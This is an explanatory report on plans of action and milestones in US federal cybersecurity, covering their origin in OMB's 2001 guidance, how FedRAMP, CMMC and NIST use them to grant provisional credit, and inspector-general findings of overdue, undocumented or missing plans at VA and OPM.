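# Plans of Action and Milestones: Provisional Credit for Unfinished Security Controls

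## What a plan of action and milestones is and what it earns

A plan of action and milestones (POA&M, or "plan" for short) is a written record of a known security gap in a computer system. It lists the fix, an owner, the resources, the interim steps and a completion date. US federal agencies have kept such plans since the White House budget office asked for them in a 2001 memorandum, and cloud providers and defense contractors later adopted them. Plans help managers track repairs, and they also let an organization pass a security review before it has finished the security work.

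Harbor Records, an invented company, stores case files for a federal agency on its cloud service. In March 2022 an outside assessor checks the service against a list of required safeguards and finds one missing. The backup servers log every login, but nobody reads the logs, so an intruder in the backups could go unnoticed for months. Harbor Records cannot fix this before launch, so it writes down the planned fix, who will do the work and a deadline of June 30. In April the service receives permission to run with the gap still open.

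Real systems also start operating with open findings. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2024), found that the Internal Revenue Service authorized the pilot of Direct File, its free online tax-filing service, with eight moderate and low risks that security assessments had identified.

Most experience with plans comes from three sets of rules. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires every federal agency to keep them, as TIGTA's *Security Weaknesses Are Not Timely Resolved and Effectively Managed* (2025) explains. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets the security requirements that cloud providers must meet to serve federal agencies. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires certain defense contractors to meet a set security level to win contracts, under the rule in the Federal Register's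 *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

The same question arises for AI developers that build and sell models now and promise to strengthen security for the models' weights later. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Finishing the security work after a theft does not undo the theft.

### Controls, assessments and authorization

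A control is a safeguard that a security standard calls for. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the federal catalog of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Harbor Records has failed control AU-6, which requires an organization to review its system's audit records at a set frequency for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity, report its findings to designated people, and adjust the level of review when the risk changes.

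An assessment tests whether controls are in place correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome, according to the CMMC definition in the eCFR's *Acronyms and definitions*. A documented control can therefore still fail. The handbook on plans from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the large federal health insurance programs, distinguishes between design and operations deficiencies. In a design deficiency, the control is missing or could not do its job even if it ran as designed. In an operations deficiency, the design is sound, but the control does not run that way or the person running it lacks the qualifications or skill to do it well. Either one leaves a gap, meaning a control that an assessment found missing or only partly in place.

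An authorization to operate is a separate decision by a senior official that a federal system may run despite its remaining risk, including the risk from unfinished controls. The official must be a federal employee, and NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, in its December 2018 revision, forbids delegating the acceptance of risk. Under CMMC, a contractor with unfinished controls can receive a status if its score is high enough, and no official weighs the risk of the individual system.

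### The plan in the authorization package

Writing a plan is itself a control, CA-5 in the NIST catalog. An organization must document how it will correct the weaknesses its assessment found and reduce or eliminate known vulnerabilities. It must then update the plan at a set interval, using new assessments, audits and monitoring. Harbor Records therefore satisfies CA-5 by documenting its failure to meet AU-6 in a plan. CA-5 sets no deadline for repairs and no limit on the number or kind of gaps in a plan. Any such restrictions must come from the program that applies the control or the official who signs.

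That official decides on the basis of an authorization package. It contains an executive summary, a security plan describing existing and planned controls, an assessment report recording what the assessor found, and the POA&M, which sets out what the organization will do about those findings. In NIST's framework, each task in the POA&M carries a recommendation for completion before or after authorization, and the second option allows credit for unfinished work. The official reads the report and the plan together to determine which risks the organization must reduce first.

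The authorization comes with terms and conditions and usually an end date. An organization with strong enough continuous monitoring can go without the end date, in which case the official reviews the risk at regular intervals. Either way, someone is supposed to look at the old gaps again. After a repair, assessors retest the control and add the new result to their report. They leave the original finding unchanged, so the report still shows which gaps were open when the official signed.

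### One entry from discovery to closure

FedRAMP's guide to the plan template (2021) describes 28 columns for each open item. Many deal with special cases, such as false alarms. The table shows the main columns, filled in for Harbor Records' missing log review.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | V-41 |
| Control | AU-6, audit record review |
| Weakness | Backup servers record logins; nobody reviews the records |
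| Source of the finding | Third-party assessor, through staff interviews |
| Assets | Backup servers BKP-01 and BKP-02 |
| Point of contact | Head of security operations |
| Resources | 120 staff hours, no new software |
| Original detection date | March 1, 2022 |
| Original risk rating | Moderate |
| Scheduled completion date | June 30, 2022 |
| Planned milestones | Name a reviewer and write the procedure (April 29); send backup logs to the central log system (May 20); start weekly reviews (June 3); check the first four reviews (June 30) |
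| Milestone changes | Log transfer now due May 27, because a firewall blocked the feed |
| Status date | June 30, 2022, work complete and evidence on file |

The risk rating can determine whether a plan is enough. Suppose Harbor Records sought its authorization from the Joint Authorization Board, the panel that then reviewed cloud services for the whole government. The board required applicants to fix every high or critical finding before they could receive a provisional authorization, so a plan would not have helped if the assessor had rated the unread logs high. A moderate finding could wait up to 90 days after the authorization.

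A vague promise tends to show in its milestones. CMS publishes good and bad examples of milestones for this weakness. The bad example has one milestone, to ensure that someone periodically reviews the audit logs, and one date. The good example has four dated steps: check that policy requires the review, identify the system owner, set up communication and training, and schedule a follow-up to see whether the reviews are happening. With only the single milestone, a supervisor learns nothing about progress until its date has passed.

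Under FedRAMP's guide, a provider could not change the detection date, scheduled completion date or planned milestones once it had recorded them, and it entered later changes in a separate column. In the table, the one-week delay in the log transfer therefore appears beside the original date of May 20. At CMS, the scheduled date also cannot change after an agency has reported a gap to the budget office, and a new estimate goes into a different field. One exception applied to FedRAMP providers waiting for another company's patch. They did not count as late as long as they checked in with that company every 30 days, and they could overwrite the completion date once the patch came out.

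On June 30 Harbor Records has four weeks of review records, so it moves the entry to the worksheet for closed items and keeps the evidence ready for inspection. The authorizing official can ask for that evidence at any time, but the outside assessor doesn't verify it until the next periodic assessment, which may be months away. Until someone checks, the item is closed without outside verification. The more recent guidance in CMS's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, reviewed in February 2026, requires a team to supply proof, such as a test result, a new procedure or a screenshot of the patch. Nobody should mark a finding complete until that proof shows the problem is gone.

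### Provisional credit and what it resembles

Provisional credit means passing an assessment, or getting permission to operate, based on a plan to close the remaining gaps later. The credit can be worth a lot of money. Under the Defense Department's 2025 contract rule in the Federal Register, a company can win a contract with only a conditional CMMC status, which lasts up to 180 days.

Accepting a risk indefinitely differs from granting provisional credit, because nobody has promised a repair. In the NIST framework, an accepted gap needs no entry in the plan. It stays in the assessment report, and the organization monitors the risk for changes. CMS requires a written justification and a review at least once a year. CMMC has the "enduring exception" for equipment that cannot feasibly comply, such as some medical devices, and FedRAMP's 2026 rules have a category of accepted vulnerabilities.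 In practice, the distinction between accepting a risk and planning a repair is less firm than the definitions suggest. The CMS handbook allows a security officer who cannot produce a timely plan to ask for acceptance of the risk until a repair becomes possible. This defers the repair without setting a date, and it could be used to get out of a plan that is going badly.

A compensating control is a substitute safeguard that reduces the same risk by other means. Harbor Records might cut off all remote access to its backup servers, so that the unread login records matter less. This protects the files immediately, which a plan alone does not do. An organization may use both. CMS requires compensating controls while a gap from a government audit remains open. A FedRAMP provider could cite them when requesting a lower risk rating, which could allow a later completion date if the official agreed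 to it.

The eCFR separates a POA&M from what CMMC calls an operational plan of action, a list of fixes that arise from routine maintenance. The contractor chooses the list's format, and it needs no timeline. It covers temporary deficiencies, which are problems that arise after a requirement is in place and that have a fix available or on the way. A first rollout that is still in progress does not generally qualify. A contractor can list the repair of log software that broke last week, but not log reviews it has never started. FedRAMP made a similar distinction for automated scans, which constantly find new flaws. From 2018, a provider had to add a scan finding to its POA&M only once the repair was late.

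### Four design choices

Any scheme of provisional credit has to define which gaps qualify. NIST leaves this to the authorizing official. FedRAMP and CMMC set caps, which limit how many gaps, or which ones, an organization may leave to a plan. FedRAMP bars high and critical findings at the board's initial authorization. CMMC caps by level and by score. Its *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* allow no plans at Level 1, the lowest, and at Level 2 allow them only if the contractor scores at least 80 percent of the number of requirements and meets further conditions.

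The scheme also has to set how long a gap may stay open and when that period starts. CMS allows 15 days for a critical weakness, 30 for a high one, 90 for a moderate one and 365 for a low one, counted from when someone identifies the weakness, even if the plan comes later. FedRAMP's 2021 guide let the 90 days for a moderate finding in the initial assessment start at authorization. For Harbor Records, with a moderate finding on March 1 and an authorization on April 4, the deadline is May 30 under the CMS rule and July 3 under FedRAMP's.

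Programs differ in who verifies closure. At CMS, the system's own security officer closes low- and moderate-risk items, subject to spot checks, while a separate risk adviser closes high-risk and critical ones. If a penetration test (a simulated attack) exposed the gap, the testers close the item after a retest. CMMC has a dedicated closeout assessment, which covers only the requirements the contractor failed the first time. Whoever did the original assessment generally does the closeout too, so a contractor that assessed itself also certifies its own fixes. This has mattered more since July 2026, when the Defense Department kept self-assessments but dropped its planned requirement for third-party certification pending a review, as Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*.

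The last choice is what happens when the organization misses its date. At CMS the item's status changes to "Delayed", and the team must record a justification and a new estimate. The system keeps running unless the authorizing official decides that the risk is no longer acceptable. That is a hard decision to make over one late repair, because by then the agency may depend on the system every day. Under CMMC the conditional status expires automatically if the contractor has not closed its gaps within the 180 days.

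## From budget tool to condition of authorization: federal agencies from 2001

The plan of action and milestones began as a way to tie security repairs to funding. In October 2000 Congress passed the Government Information Security Reform Act, which required every agency to review its own security each year and called for a separate evaluation, usually by the agency's inspector general, its independent internal auditor. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, collected the results. In June 2001 it told agencies to submit plans by October 31 for fixing every weakness. Several agencies asked what such a plan should look like. Two weeks before the deadline, OMB's director replied with memorandum M-02-01, *Guidance for Preparing and Submitting Security Plans of Action and Milestones* (Daniels, 2001), which included an eight-column spreadsheet and samples for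 an imaginary "Department of Good Works".

### The 2001 spreadsheet

An agency had to fill in a separate sheet for every program and system with a known weakness. Besides the weaknesses found in the agency's own annual review, the sheet or an accompanying plan had to include findings from financial audits and from the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits agencies for Congress.

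The eight columns held the weakness, the responsible office, the resources needed, the scheduled completion date, the milestones, any changes to the milestones, the source of the finding and the status. Most of the fields in Harbor Records' entry come from this list. The 2001 sheet had no column for a risk rating or a detection date, so readers could not easily tell which weaknesses were dangerous or how long each had been open.

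Each sheet for a budgeted project carried the project's identifier from the agency's budget request. The agency also had to state whether the money for a repair would come from existing funds or a new request, and briefly justify any new request. OMB wanted to compare a system's weaknesses with the sum the agency was requesting for that system, but it did not treat the plan as a request for funds. At first the cost column held little information. In the 2001 sample for a single system, five of the six repairs needed no resources. In the 2004 version, four of the same six had costs listed, from $5,000 to $50,000.

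Daniels barred agencies from changing the scheduled completion date or the milestones once they had entered them, a rule that FedRAMP's guide later followed. Agencies recorded the actual finishing date under "Status" and could write "Completed" only after they had fully resolved the weakness and tested the fix. The memorandum contradicted its own rule on dates, because its list of columns that agencies must never alter left out the completion date and included the column meant for changes. OMB corrected the list in 2003.

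The fixed dates mattered because agencies reported progress against them in quarterly updates, starting on January 31, 2002. Each agency's chief information officer sent OMB five numbers: the weaknesses in the original plans, those fixed on time, those on track for the original date, those delayed, and those newly discovered. Agencies had to explain delays briefly. Re-dating, or moving a completion date so that a plan no longer appears overdue, would have shifted weaknesses from the delayed count to the on-track count. The rule forbade re-dating, but agencies compiled the counts themselves.

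### The problem OMB wanted to solve

OMB explained its reasons for requiring the plans in its first summary for Congress, the *FY 2001 Report to Congress on Federal Government Information Security Reform* of February 2002. The report describes significant deficiencies at many agencies in every important area of security. OMB, GAO and the inspectors general had known of such problems for years, and many of the agencies' improvements were reactions to the latest audit findings. Senior leaders had not kept control of security, and almost no agency could show that it held officials accountable for it. OMB wrote that it required the plans to keep the yearly reporting from becoming a "bureaucratic paper drill".

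Agencies planned to spend about $2.7 billion on security in fiscal year 2002, out of about $48 billion for information technology. OMB compared each agency's spending with its performance and found no sign that those that spent more did better. The plan therefore addressed management rather than funding. It listed a responsible office and a deadline, and agencies had to revisit the matter every quarter. OMB backed the plan with a policy of stopping funds for projects that did not adequately address security.

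A year later many agencies were still reporting the same weaknesses, such as systems with no security plan or no authorization. OMB's *FY 2002 Report to Congress on Federal Government Information Security Reform* (2003) lists about 500 systems in the 2004 budget, worth nearly $18 billion, as "at-risk" wholly or partly because of security. An agency could not go ahead with such a system in that budget year until it had addressed the weaknesses. Most of the problems were in systems that were already running, with an outdated authorization or none.

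OMB also reported progress, but its figures overstated the agencies' improvement. The share of systems authorized after a security evaluation rose from 26 percent in 2001 to 47 percent in 2002. In *Information Security*, his testimony for GAO to a House subcommittee, Dacey (2003) attributed much of this rise to NASA, which had reported on a sample of 221 critical systems in the first year and on all 1,641 systems in the second. Excluding NASA reduced the gains on OMB's main measures from 18–27 percentage points to 3–10. With NASA removed from OMB's table, the share of authorized systems rose from about 31 to about 37 percent. More than half of the systems that agencies reported for 2002 (4,185 of 7,957) were running without written authorization.

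### Congress asks to see the plans

The link to the budget also restricted who could see the plans, and GAO objected to this early. In August 2001 OMB told agencies that the material their chief information officers prepared for it was "predecisional", or part of the private deliberations behind the president's budget, so agencies could not release it to the public, Congress or GAO. A House subcommittee intervened and obtained the agencies' executive summaries, but OMB withheld the plans.

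GAO's *Information Security* (2002) argued that this left Congress unable to do its part. The president was asking for $4.2 billion for information security in fiscal year 2003, and members had to vote on it without seeing what agencies had promised to fix, by when or at what cost. GAO could not judge the plans either. It had some reason to worry about them, since its earlier audits had found that some items on other corrective action plans had not been independently verified.

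GAO recommended that agencies release information on the weaknesses, their relative priority, the planned actions, the time frames and the quarterly updates. It also wanted inspectors general to assess the plans independently. OMB generally agreed, but refused to have agencies prepare a version of the current year's plans for Congress because it thought the budget information would be hard to remove. GAO replied that this would delay proper oversight for another year. Both positions had merit, because OMB's ability to use the plans in budget decisions gave them force but also made them budget documents.

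OMB compromised in July 2002 with memorandum M-02-09, *Reporting Instructions for the Government Information Security Reform Act* (Daniels, 2002), which replaced the first memorandum. It let agencies give Congress five of the eight columns on request: the weakness, the milestones, the changes to them, the source and the status. Agencies still withheld the responsible office, the cost and the scheduled completion date. Congress could often infer the completion date, however, because each milestone had its own date and the last one usually fell on the completion date in OMB's sample. The spreadsheet still had no column for the priorities GAO had requested.

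### What inspectors general had to check

In its 2002 memorandum, OMB also asked inspectors general to verify that an agency's plans covered all its known security weaknesses and that managers used the plans as their main tool for tracking repairs.

The first plans were poor. Dacey reported that 14 inspectors general had said whether their agency's plan covered all the significant weaknesses already identified, and nine of them had said it did not. Most agencies did not rank their weaknesses, so it was hard to tell whether they were working on the worst ones. Some plans did not include current status. Three inspectors general said their agencies had no central system for tracking repairs, and one doubted the accuracy of fixes that the agency had reported without verification. Dacey also warned that unrealistic completion dates limited the plans' usefulness. The 14 responses do not describe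 the whole government, but leaving a known weakness out of a plan is serious in any agency, because someone relying on the plan can see that a repair is late but not that a weakness is missing.

By then Congress had made the yearly reviews permanent through the Federal Information Security Management Act of December 2002, the first of two laws known as FISMA. The 2000 act had already required a process for correcting significant deficiencies. The new law made agencies report on that process every year to Congress as well as OMB, and it also covered systems that contractors run for agencies. FedRAMP later adapted the agency spreadsheet for cloud providers, one group of these contractors.

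OMB's instructions under the new law came in August 2003, in memorandum M-03-19. Bolten (2003), in *Reporting Instructions for the Federal Information Security Management Act*, gave inspectors general eight criteria to answer with yes or no:

- Program officials keep a plan for every system of theirs that has a weakness.
- They report their progress to the chief information officer at least quarterly.
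- The chief information officer keeps plans for the systems that he or she runs.
- The chief information officer tracks all the agency's plans centrally, at least quarterly.
- The agency and its inspector general treat the plan as the authoritative tool for monitoring repairs.
- Each system's plan ties directly to the budget request for that system.
- The inspector general takes part in the process and has access to the plans.
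- The process ranks weaknesses, so that significant ones get timely attention and the resources they need.

Only the last of the eight criteria concerns how soon weaknesses are fixed. The others cover who keeps the plans, who sees them and what they connect to. An agency could meet all eight while fixing many minor weaknesses late.

OMB also kept the checking fairly light, asking for an evaluation of a representative sample of systems rather than a full audit. Inspectors general had to assess how reliable the data were for the systems they had examined, but did not have to validate the agency's performance figures. A year later, OMB specified that they should verify completed repairs as well as the weaknesses themselves. Bolten (2004), in *FY 2004 Reporting Instructions for the Federal Information Security Management Act* (M-04-25), required agencies to share their plans with the inspector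 general for that purpose. OMB stopped collecting the full plans on a schedule and instead requested them when it wanted them, though the quarterly summaries continued.

### How the plan entered the authorization decision

Before plans of action and milestones were introduced, OMB policy already required a manager to accept a system's risk in writing, and to do so again at least every three years or after a significant change. The 2001 sample plan shows that authorization and the plan were only loosely connected at first. It lists "No written management authorization prior to system operations" as a weakness and schedules the approval for December. The imaginary system is already running, and the agency is using the plan to obtain an authorization that the system should have had from the start.

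OMB's scorecard linked plans more closely to authorizations. Under the President's Management Agenda, the administration's program for improving agency management, OMB rated each agency red, yellow or green on electronic government. An agency that failed the security criteria could not move up to yellow or green, however well it did otherwise. From 2003, green for security required three things: steady progress in closing weaknesses through the plans, an inspector general's confirmation that the agency had a department-wide plan process, and proper security for 90 percent of its operational systems, with authorization given as an example. Yellow required steady progress and either the inspector general's confirmation or proper security for 80 percent of systems.

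Agencies therefore had a reason to get authorizations signed as well as to close weaknesses, and a signature could come much sooner than the repairs. An authorized system with many open weaknesses could count as much toward the scorecard percentage as one with no open weaknesses.

A good plan could also allow a less thorough annual review, which every system had to undergo. From 2002, OMB let agencies vary the depth of this review based on factors including how thorough the previous year's had been, and whether the agency had an adequate plan for the system's weaknesses and was carrying it out successfully. This was a modest form of credit that depended on repairs the agency had made as well as those it had promised.

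The plan became part of the authorization decision through NIST, the standards institute. Bolten's 2004 memorandum required agencies to follow NIST's new guide to certification and accreditation, Special Publication 800-37, for any such work begun after the guide became final. Certification was the older name for the security evaluation, and accreditation for the official's approval. Later revisions of the guide became the Risk Management Framework, whose authorization package includes the plan. The plan, which OMB had designed to track repairs after a review, now helped officials decide whether a system could run before the repairs were finished.

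In 2004 OMB did end one kind of provisional credit by making clear that only a "full and final" authorization counted. Some agencies had been counting systems with only an interim authorization as authorized. Dacey described one agency that reported 43 percent of its systems as authorized, but its inspector general found that more than a quarter of those were running on interim approvals and did not meet all the security requirements. Even after 2004, an official could sign a full authorization for a system with open weaknesses and decide how much unfinished work to accept.

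The 2004 memorandum also added the first measure of severity to the spreadsheet. Agencies had to label each entry as a significant deficiency, a reportable condition or another weakness. A significant deficiency is a weakness so serious that the agency head and outside agencies must know of it, and it calls for "immediate or near-immediate corrective action". A reportable condition is important enough to bring to management's attention, but the agency may schedule its repair over a longer period.

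OMB did not define "near-immediate" as a number of days, and its instructions for filling in the plan set no limit on how many weaknesses an agency could list or how far ahead it could schedule a repair. Agencies also had to use judgment in choosing the label, weighing the actual risk case by case. Bolten pointed out that never having authorized a system is worse than letting an authorization expire, and that leaving controls untested matters far more on a high-risk national security system than on a low-risk public website. This flexibility suited a government with thousands of very different systems, but it gave officials under pressure to sign no fixed rule to cite.

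### Interim approval at the Defense Department

The Defense Department reported weaknesses and approved systems under separate rules. From 2001 OMB excused national security systems and certain defense systems from the standard spreadsheet, because a list of their weaknesses would be especially sensitive, and made special reporting arrangements with the department. According to a Department of the Navy transition guide, the DoD Information Assurance Certification and Accreditation Process (DIACAP) replaced an older approval procedure on November 28, 2007, and all defense systems had to move to it. The DIACAP rules, in the Department of Defense's *DoDI 8510.01* (2007), set up one process for the whole department and expressed its security requirements as a common set of controls.

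A Department of Defense glossary lists four possible outcomes of an accreditation decision: an authorization to operate, an interim authorization to operate, an interim authorization to test, and a denial. A system's status therefore showed whether its approval was full or interim, without anyone having to read its list of weaknesses. Civilian agencies issued interim approvals too, but after 2004 a system with one counted as unauthorized in their reports to OMB. For the system to count as authorized, an official had to sign a full authorization, and then only the supporting documents showed how much work remained.

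In March 2014, the Department of Defense replaced DIACAP with a version of NIST's framework under *Risk Management Framework (RMF) for DoD Information Technology (IT)* (2014), which kept the number 8510.01. According to InformationWeek's *Defense Department Adopts NIST Security Standards* (2014), this was the first time defense and civilian agencies had aligned their security standards. Congress also replaced the 2002 law that year with the current FISMA, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Inspectors general still find many agency plans overdue.

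## Overdue and never-closed plans: what GAO and inspectors general found

Under OMB's 2001 rules, agencies counted their own late repairs. The yearly FISMA audits provide an outside check, and those of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) are especially informative about plans. VA, which runs hospitals and pays benefits, had more than 22,000 open plans in fiscal year 2024. OPM, which holds personal data on federal employees, had long-overdue plans for most of its systems in 2014, the year before it reported large thefts of that data. Two agencies can't represent the whole government, but TIGTA's 2025 report shows that the Internal Revenue Service also had late repairs.

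### How many repairs run late

The accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen audits VA's security for the department's office of inspector general (OIG). VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) covered 49 major applications and support systems and reported about 22,248 open plans across the department, down 15 percent from 26,197 a year earlier. Both totals may include plans that were not yet due, and the auditors did not report what share had passed their completion dates.

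GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), which followed VA's repairs to five systems, gives a better idea of how quickly weaknesses are fixed. A 2022 law required VA to hire an independent assessor, and VA chose MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. MITRE picked five systems whose compromise could severely impair VA's work and sent VA the results between September 2023 and February 2024. It reported 442 findings: 29 high-risk, 155 moderate and 258 low.

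VA reported that it had fixed 215 of the findings, just under half, by October 2024 and 379, or 86 percent, by July 2025. By then it had fixed 27 of the 29 high-risk ones. But VA policy allows 60 days to fix a high-risk weakness and 90 days for a moderate one. In July 2025, 22 of the 184 weaknesses subject to those deadlines, or 12 percent, were still open at least 16 months after MITRE had reported them. The two high-risk ones had been open for 17 to 21 months.

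VA's remediation plan of October 2024 set a completion date for each of five systems. By July 2025, three of those dates had passed. VA had finished every repair on one of the three systems, 96 of 107 on another and 47 of 56 on the third. Officials blamed the delays on a system migration and shortages of funds and staff, among other things. These repairs probably had a better chance of being finished on time than most, because Congress had ordered the assessment and GAO was checking the results.

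OPM's inspector general has counted systems with overdue items rather than the overdue items themselves. OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit* (2014) found that 38 of the agency's 47 systems had items more than 120 days overdue. OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* for fiscal year 2015 again found such items in most systems. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that another OPM audit put the figure at 43 of 46. This measure is coarse because a system with one late item counts the same as a system with fifty, so these figures do not mean that 80 or 90 percent of OPM's items were late.

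The most recent OPM audit, OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025), reports that the agency had only 208 open plans, even though its own testing had found more than 740 controls on 35 systems that were missing or only partly in place.

| Agency and period | Systems | Open plans or findings | Longest delay reported | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, fiscal year 2014 | 47 | No total; 38 systems had overdue items | More than 120 days | Outside organizations not ready for the changes, according to OPM |
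| VA, fiscal year 2024 | 49 | About 22,248 plans department-wide | No figure | Lack of accountability for individual systems |
| VA, MITRE findings, to July 2025 | 5 | 63 of 442 findings | 15 months past a plan's date | Funds, staff and a system migration |
| OPM, fiscal year 2025 | 35 | 208 plans for more than 740 unmet or partly met controls | One plan open since fiscal year 2022 | A decision to track only significant findings, according to OPM |

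### Repairs without money or an effective owner

In 2013 OPM's inspector general found plans that did not identify the resources needed for repairs. The inspector general closed the resulting recommendation when OPM showed that it had updated its plans. The 2014 audit found the same problem in the plans for nine of OPM's 47 systems. OPM then supplied the missing entries, and the office asked for nothing further.

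Listing resources in a plan does not secure the money for them. VA had plans for its unfinished high-risk repairs, but its officials still cited funding as a reason for delay. An agency can estimate a repair's cost correctly and then spend the money on something else.

Naming an owner has similar limits. At VA, a system steward and a security officer are responsible for each system's plans, but CliftonLarsonAllen found that they did not do this work consistently. It traced the faults in the plans to a lack of accountability for individual systems. The firm's audit the following year, VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), also described medical centers and data centers where several VA organizations shared a network. Ownership of certain devices on it was unclear, and so was responsibility for fixing them. VA officials told GAO that staff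 cuts had led the department to merge roles and reassign responsibilities, which made it harder to document plans.

In *Statement of Michael R. Esser*, OPM's assistant inspector general for audits told a House committee that each program office had managed the security of its own systems, often with staff who had no security background and held another full-time job (Esser, 2015). In 2012 OPM's director ordered a move to a central team of security professionals. By the 2014 audit, four of these professionals were responsible for 17 systems, and the director had approved funding to add ten more people.

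### Dates that pass without a new estimate

Recent audits of VA and OPM found plans whose completion dates had passed without anyone entering new ones, a different problem from re-dating, which hides a delay. In March 2025, the plan for one of VA's high-risk weaknesses was 15 months past its completion date. Three of the department-wide improvements that VA had promised in response to MITRE's assessment were also past their dates in July. Three OPM systems had weaknesses in encrypting data in transit, and the milestones in their plans had passed without an update.

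An expired date shows that the repair is late, but a manager can't tell from it when to expect the repair. It also suggests that nobody has looked at the plan recently. OMB's original rule on recording date changes avoided both problems.

### Closure without evidence

An agency can also close a plan before anyone has shown that the repair worked. For the fiscal year 2024 audit, CliftonLarsonAllen tested a sample of closed plans for each of 48 VA systems and found several that VA had closed with insufficient or inappropriate support. VA rejected the related recommendation and said that 99 percent of closures had all the appropriate documents. The firm replied that its samples did not show a 99 percent compliance rate, but it gave no rate of its own. The exchange in VA OIG's report therefore establishes that faulty closures occurred, but not how common they were.

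OPM did better on this point in 2014. The inspector general chose one closed item from each of ten systems and found adequate proof for all ten. The auditors picked this small sample by judgment and did not apply the result to the other systems. Even if the sample had been random, the true failure rate could have been as high as about one in four, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

Without documentation, an official deciding whether to renew a system's authorization cannot tell whether a weakness has been fixed. A technician may have installed a patch and forgotten to save the evidence, or nobody may have installed it.

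### Known gaps with no plan

Several agencies left known weaknesses out of their plans in the first years of the system, and auditors have kept finding such omissions.

In 2014, the plans for 18 of OPM's 47 systems omitted known weaknesses. Three of those systems belonged to the inspector general's own office. OPM's chief information officer objected that a central, automated system was managing all findings and working as intended. The central plan did include all 16 recommendations from the previous year's FISMA audit, but the inspector general replied that program offices had left known weaknesses out of the plans for their own systems. The inspector general reported the same problem for fiscal year 2015.

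A decade later, OPM had more than 740 unmet or partly met controls and 208 plans. One plan can cover several controls, so the difference is not an exact count of missing plans. But the inspector general concluded that OPM was not consistently writing plans for the risks it had found. OPM agreed with the recommendation to write them consistently, but added that in 2025 it had changed its process to track and close "only the significant findings to reduce paperwork and manhours".

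There is a case for OPM's approach, since staff who maintain hundreds of entries for trivial gaps have less time to repair serious ones, and NIST's framework lets an official accept a risk without a plan. But an official has to make that decision. If staff simply leave minor findings out, nobody has decided to accept the risk, and several minor gaps on one system may add up to a serious one.

VA policy requires a plan when staff cannot fix a weakness within the allowed time, so a missing plan usually means that a repair is already late. GAO found that seven high- or moderate-risk weaknesses had neither a repair nor a plan in March 2025, more than a year after MITRE had reported them. By July, VA had repaired each one or written a plan for it. In February 2026, VA OIG (2026) reported that an inspection had also found missed deadlines for multiple critical and high-risk vulnerabilities, and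 that staff had not written the required plans.

### Plans that stay open for years

In November 2025, OPM's inspector general reported that one of the agency's plans for encrypting data in transit had been open since fiscal year 2022. OPM replied that it had implemented the encryption but needed to address its plans. If so, the plan stayed open after the weakness was fixed, which is the opposite error from closing a plan without evidence of a fix. The inspector general still listed the systems as vulnerable.

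VA's backlog once included many older plans, but in its reply to the fiscal year 2024 audit, the department said it had cut the number of plans more than three years old by 90 percent. Some repairs take years for technical reasons. Many of VA's older systems have been obsolete for several years and no longer receive security updates from their makers, so VA may have to replace a system to remove the weakness. VA cannot meet a 60-day deadline in such a case, and a compensating control matters more than the date in the plan.

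OPM and its inspector general also disagreed about how much credit a long schedule deserves. OPM had open plans for several systems that did not send their security logs to its central monitoring tool. The inspector general recommended sending and analyzing the logs. OPM rejected the recommendation because its leadership had approved a phased schedule that would finish by the end of fiscal year 2026. Meanwhile, 19 of 55 systems did not meet the basic logging standard, which OMB had told agencies to reach by August 2022.

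OPM OIG replied that the schedule itself showed that OPM had not finished, and that OPM could not get the higher rating until it consistently did the work. CliftonLarsonAllen took the same position at VA, where officials answered several findings by pointing to improvements planned for as late as 2029. The firm said it could not evaluate future capabilities in a current audit. These auditors gave plans no credit in their ratings, even though an authorizing official may let a system run based on the same plan.

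### What OPM's inspector general reported before the 2015 breach

In 2015 OPM reported breaches of personal information that affected 21.5 million people, according to GAO. The stolen data included material from background investigations, which the government conducts before giving people sensitive jobs or access to secrets. The government's Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT) had already notified OPM by March 2014 that someone was taking data from its network, according to the trade magazine GCN's (2016) coverage of a House report on the breaches.

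The inspector general's staff began their yearly audit in April 2014 and published it on November 12. Besides the overdue plans on 38 systems, they reported a sudden rise in systems without a valid authorization. OPM had to reauthorize its major systems every three years, but it had not finished 11 of the 21 reauthorizations due that year, and those 11 systems kept running. The inspector general called the increase "alarming" and classed it as a material weakness, the most serious category.

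Several of the 11 were among OPM's most important systems. Two were support systems that hosted other applications, and more than 65 percent of the systems OPM itself operated depended on one or the other. Two more belonged to the office that managed background investigations, and one belonged in part to the inspector general's office.

The auditors blamed poor planning. Program offices started the authorization work too late, budgeted too little for the contractors who helped with it, or did not follow OPM's templates. The auditors also blamed the lack of consequences for offices that missed their dates, so the inspector general recommended making FISMA compliance part of each system owner's performance standards and asked the director to consider shutting down systems that lacked a valid authorization.

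OPM's chief information officer defended the agency's record on overdue plans, saying the office had assigned staff to the problem and closed most of the items that were more than 120 days overdue. The office said most of the remaining items depended on outside organizations, which often weren't ready to make the required changes. It gave the auditors evidence of formal corrective action plans for 25 of the 38 systems, and the inspector general was still waiting for evidence for the other 13.

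OPM's chief information officer agreed that authorizations should be current but disputed the label of material weakness. The office argued that some systems might need extensions until OPM finished rebuilding its network. It responded to the suggestion of a shutdown by saying that staff would keep authorizations current without interrupting OPM's work. Esser testified in June 2015 that OPM had not shut down any of the 11 systems and had put authorization work on hold during the rebuilding. He supported the rebuilding but wanted authorizations to continue because the rebuilding was likely to take a long time.

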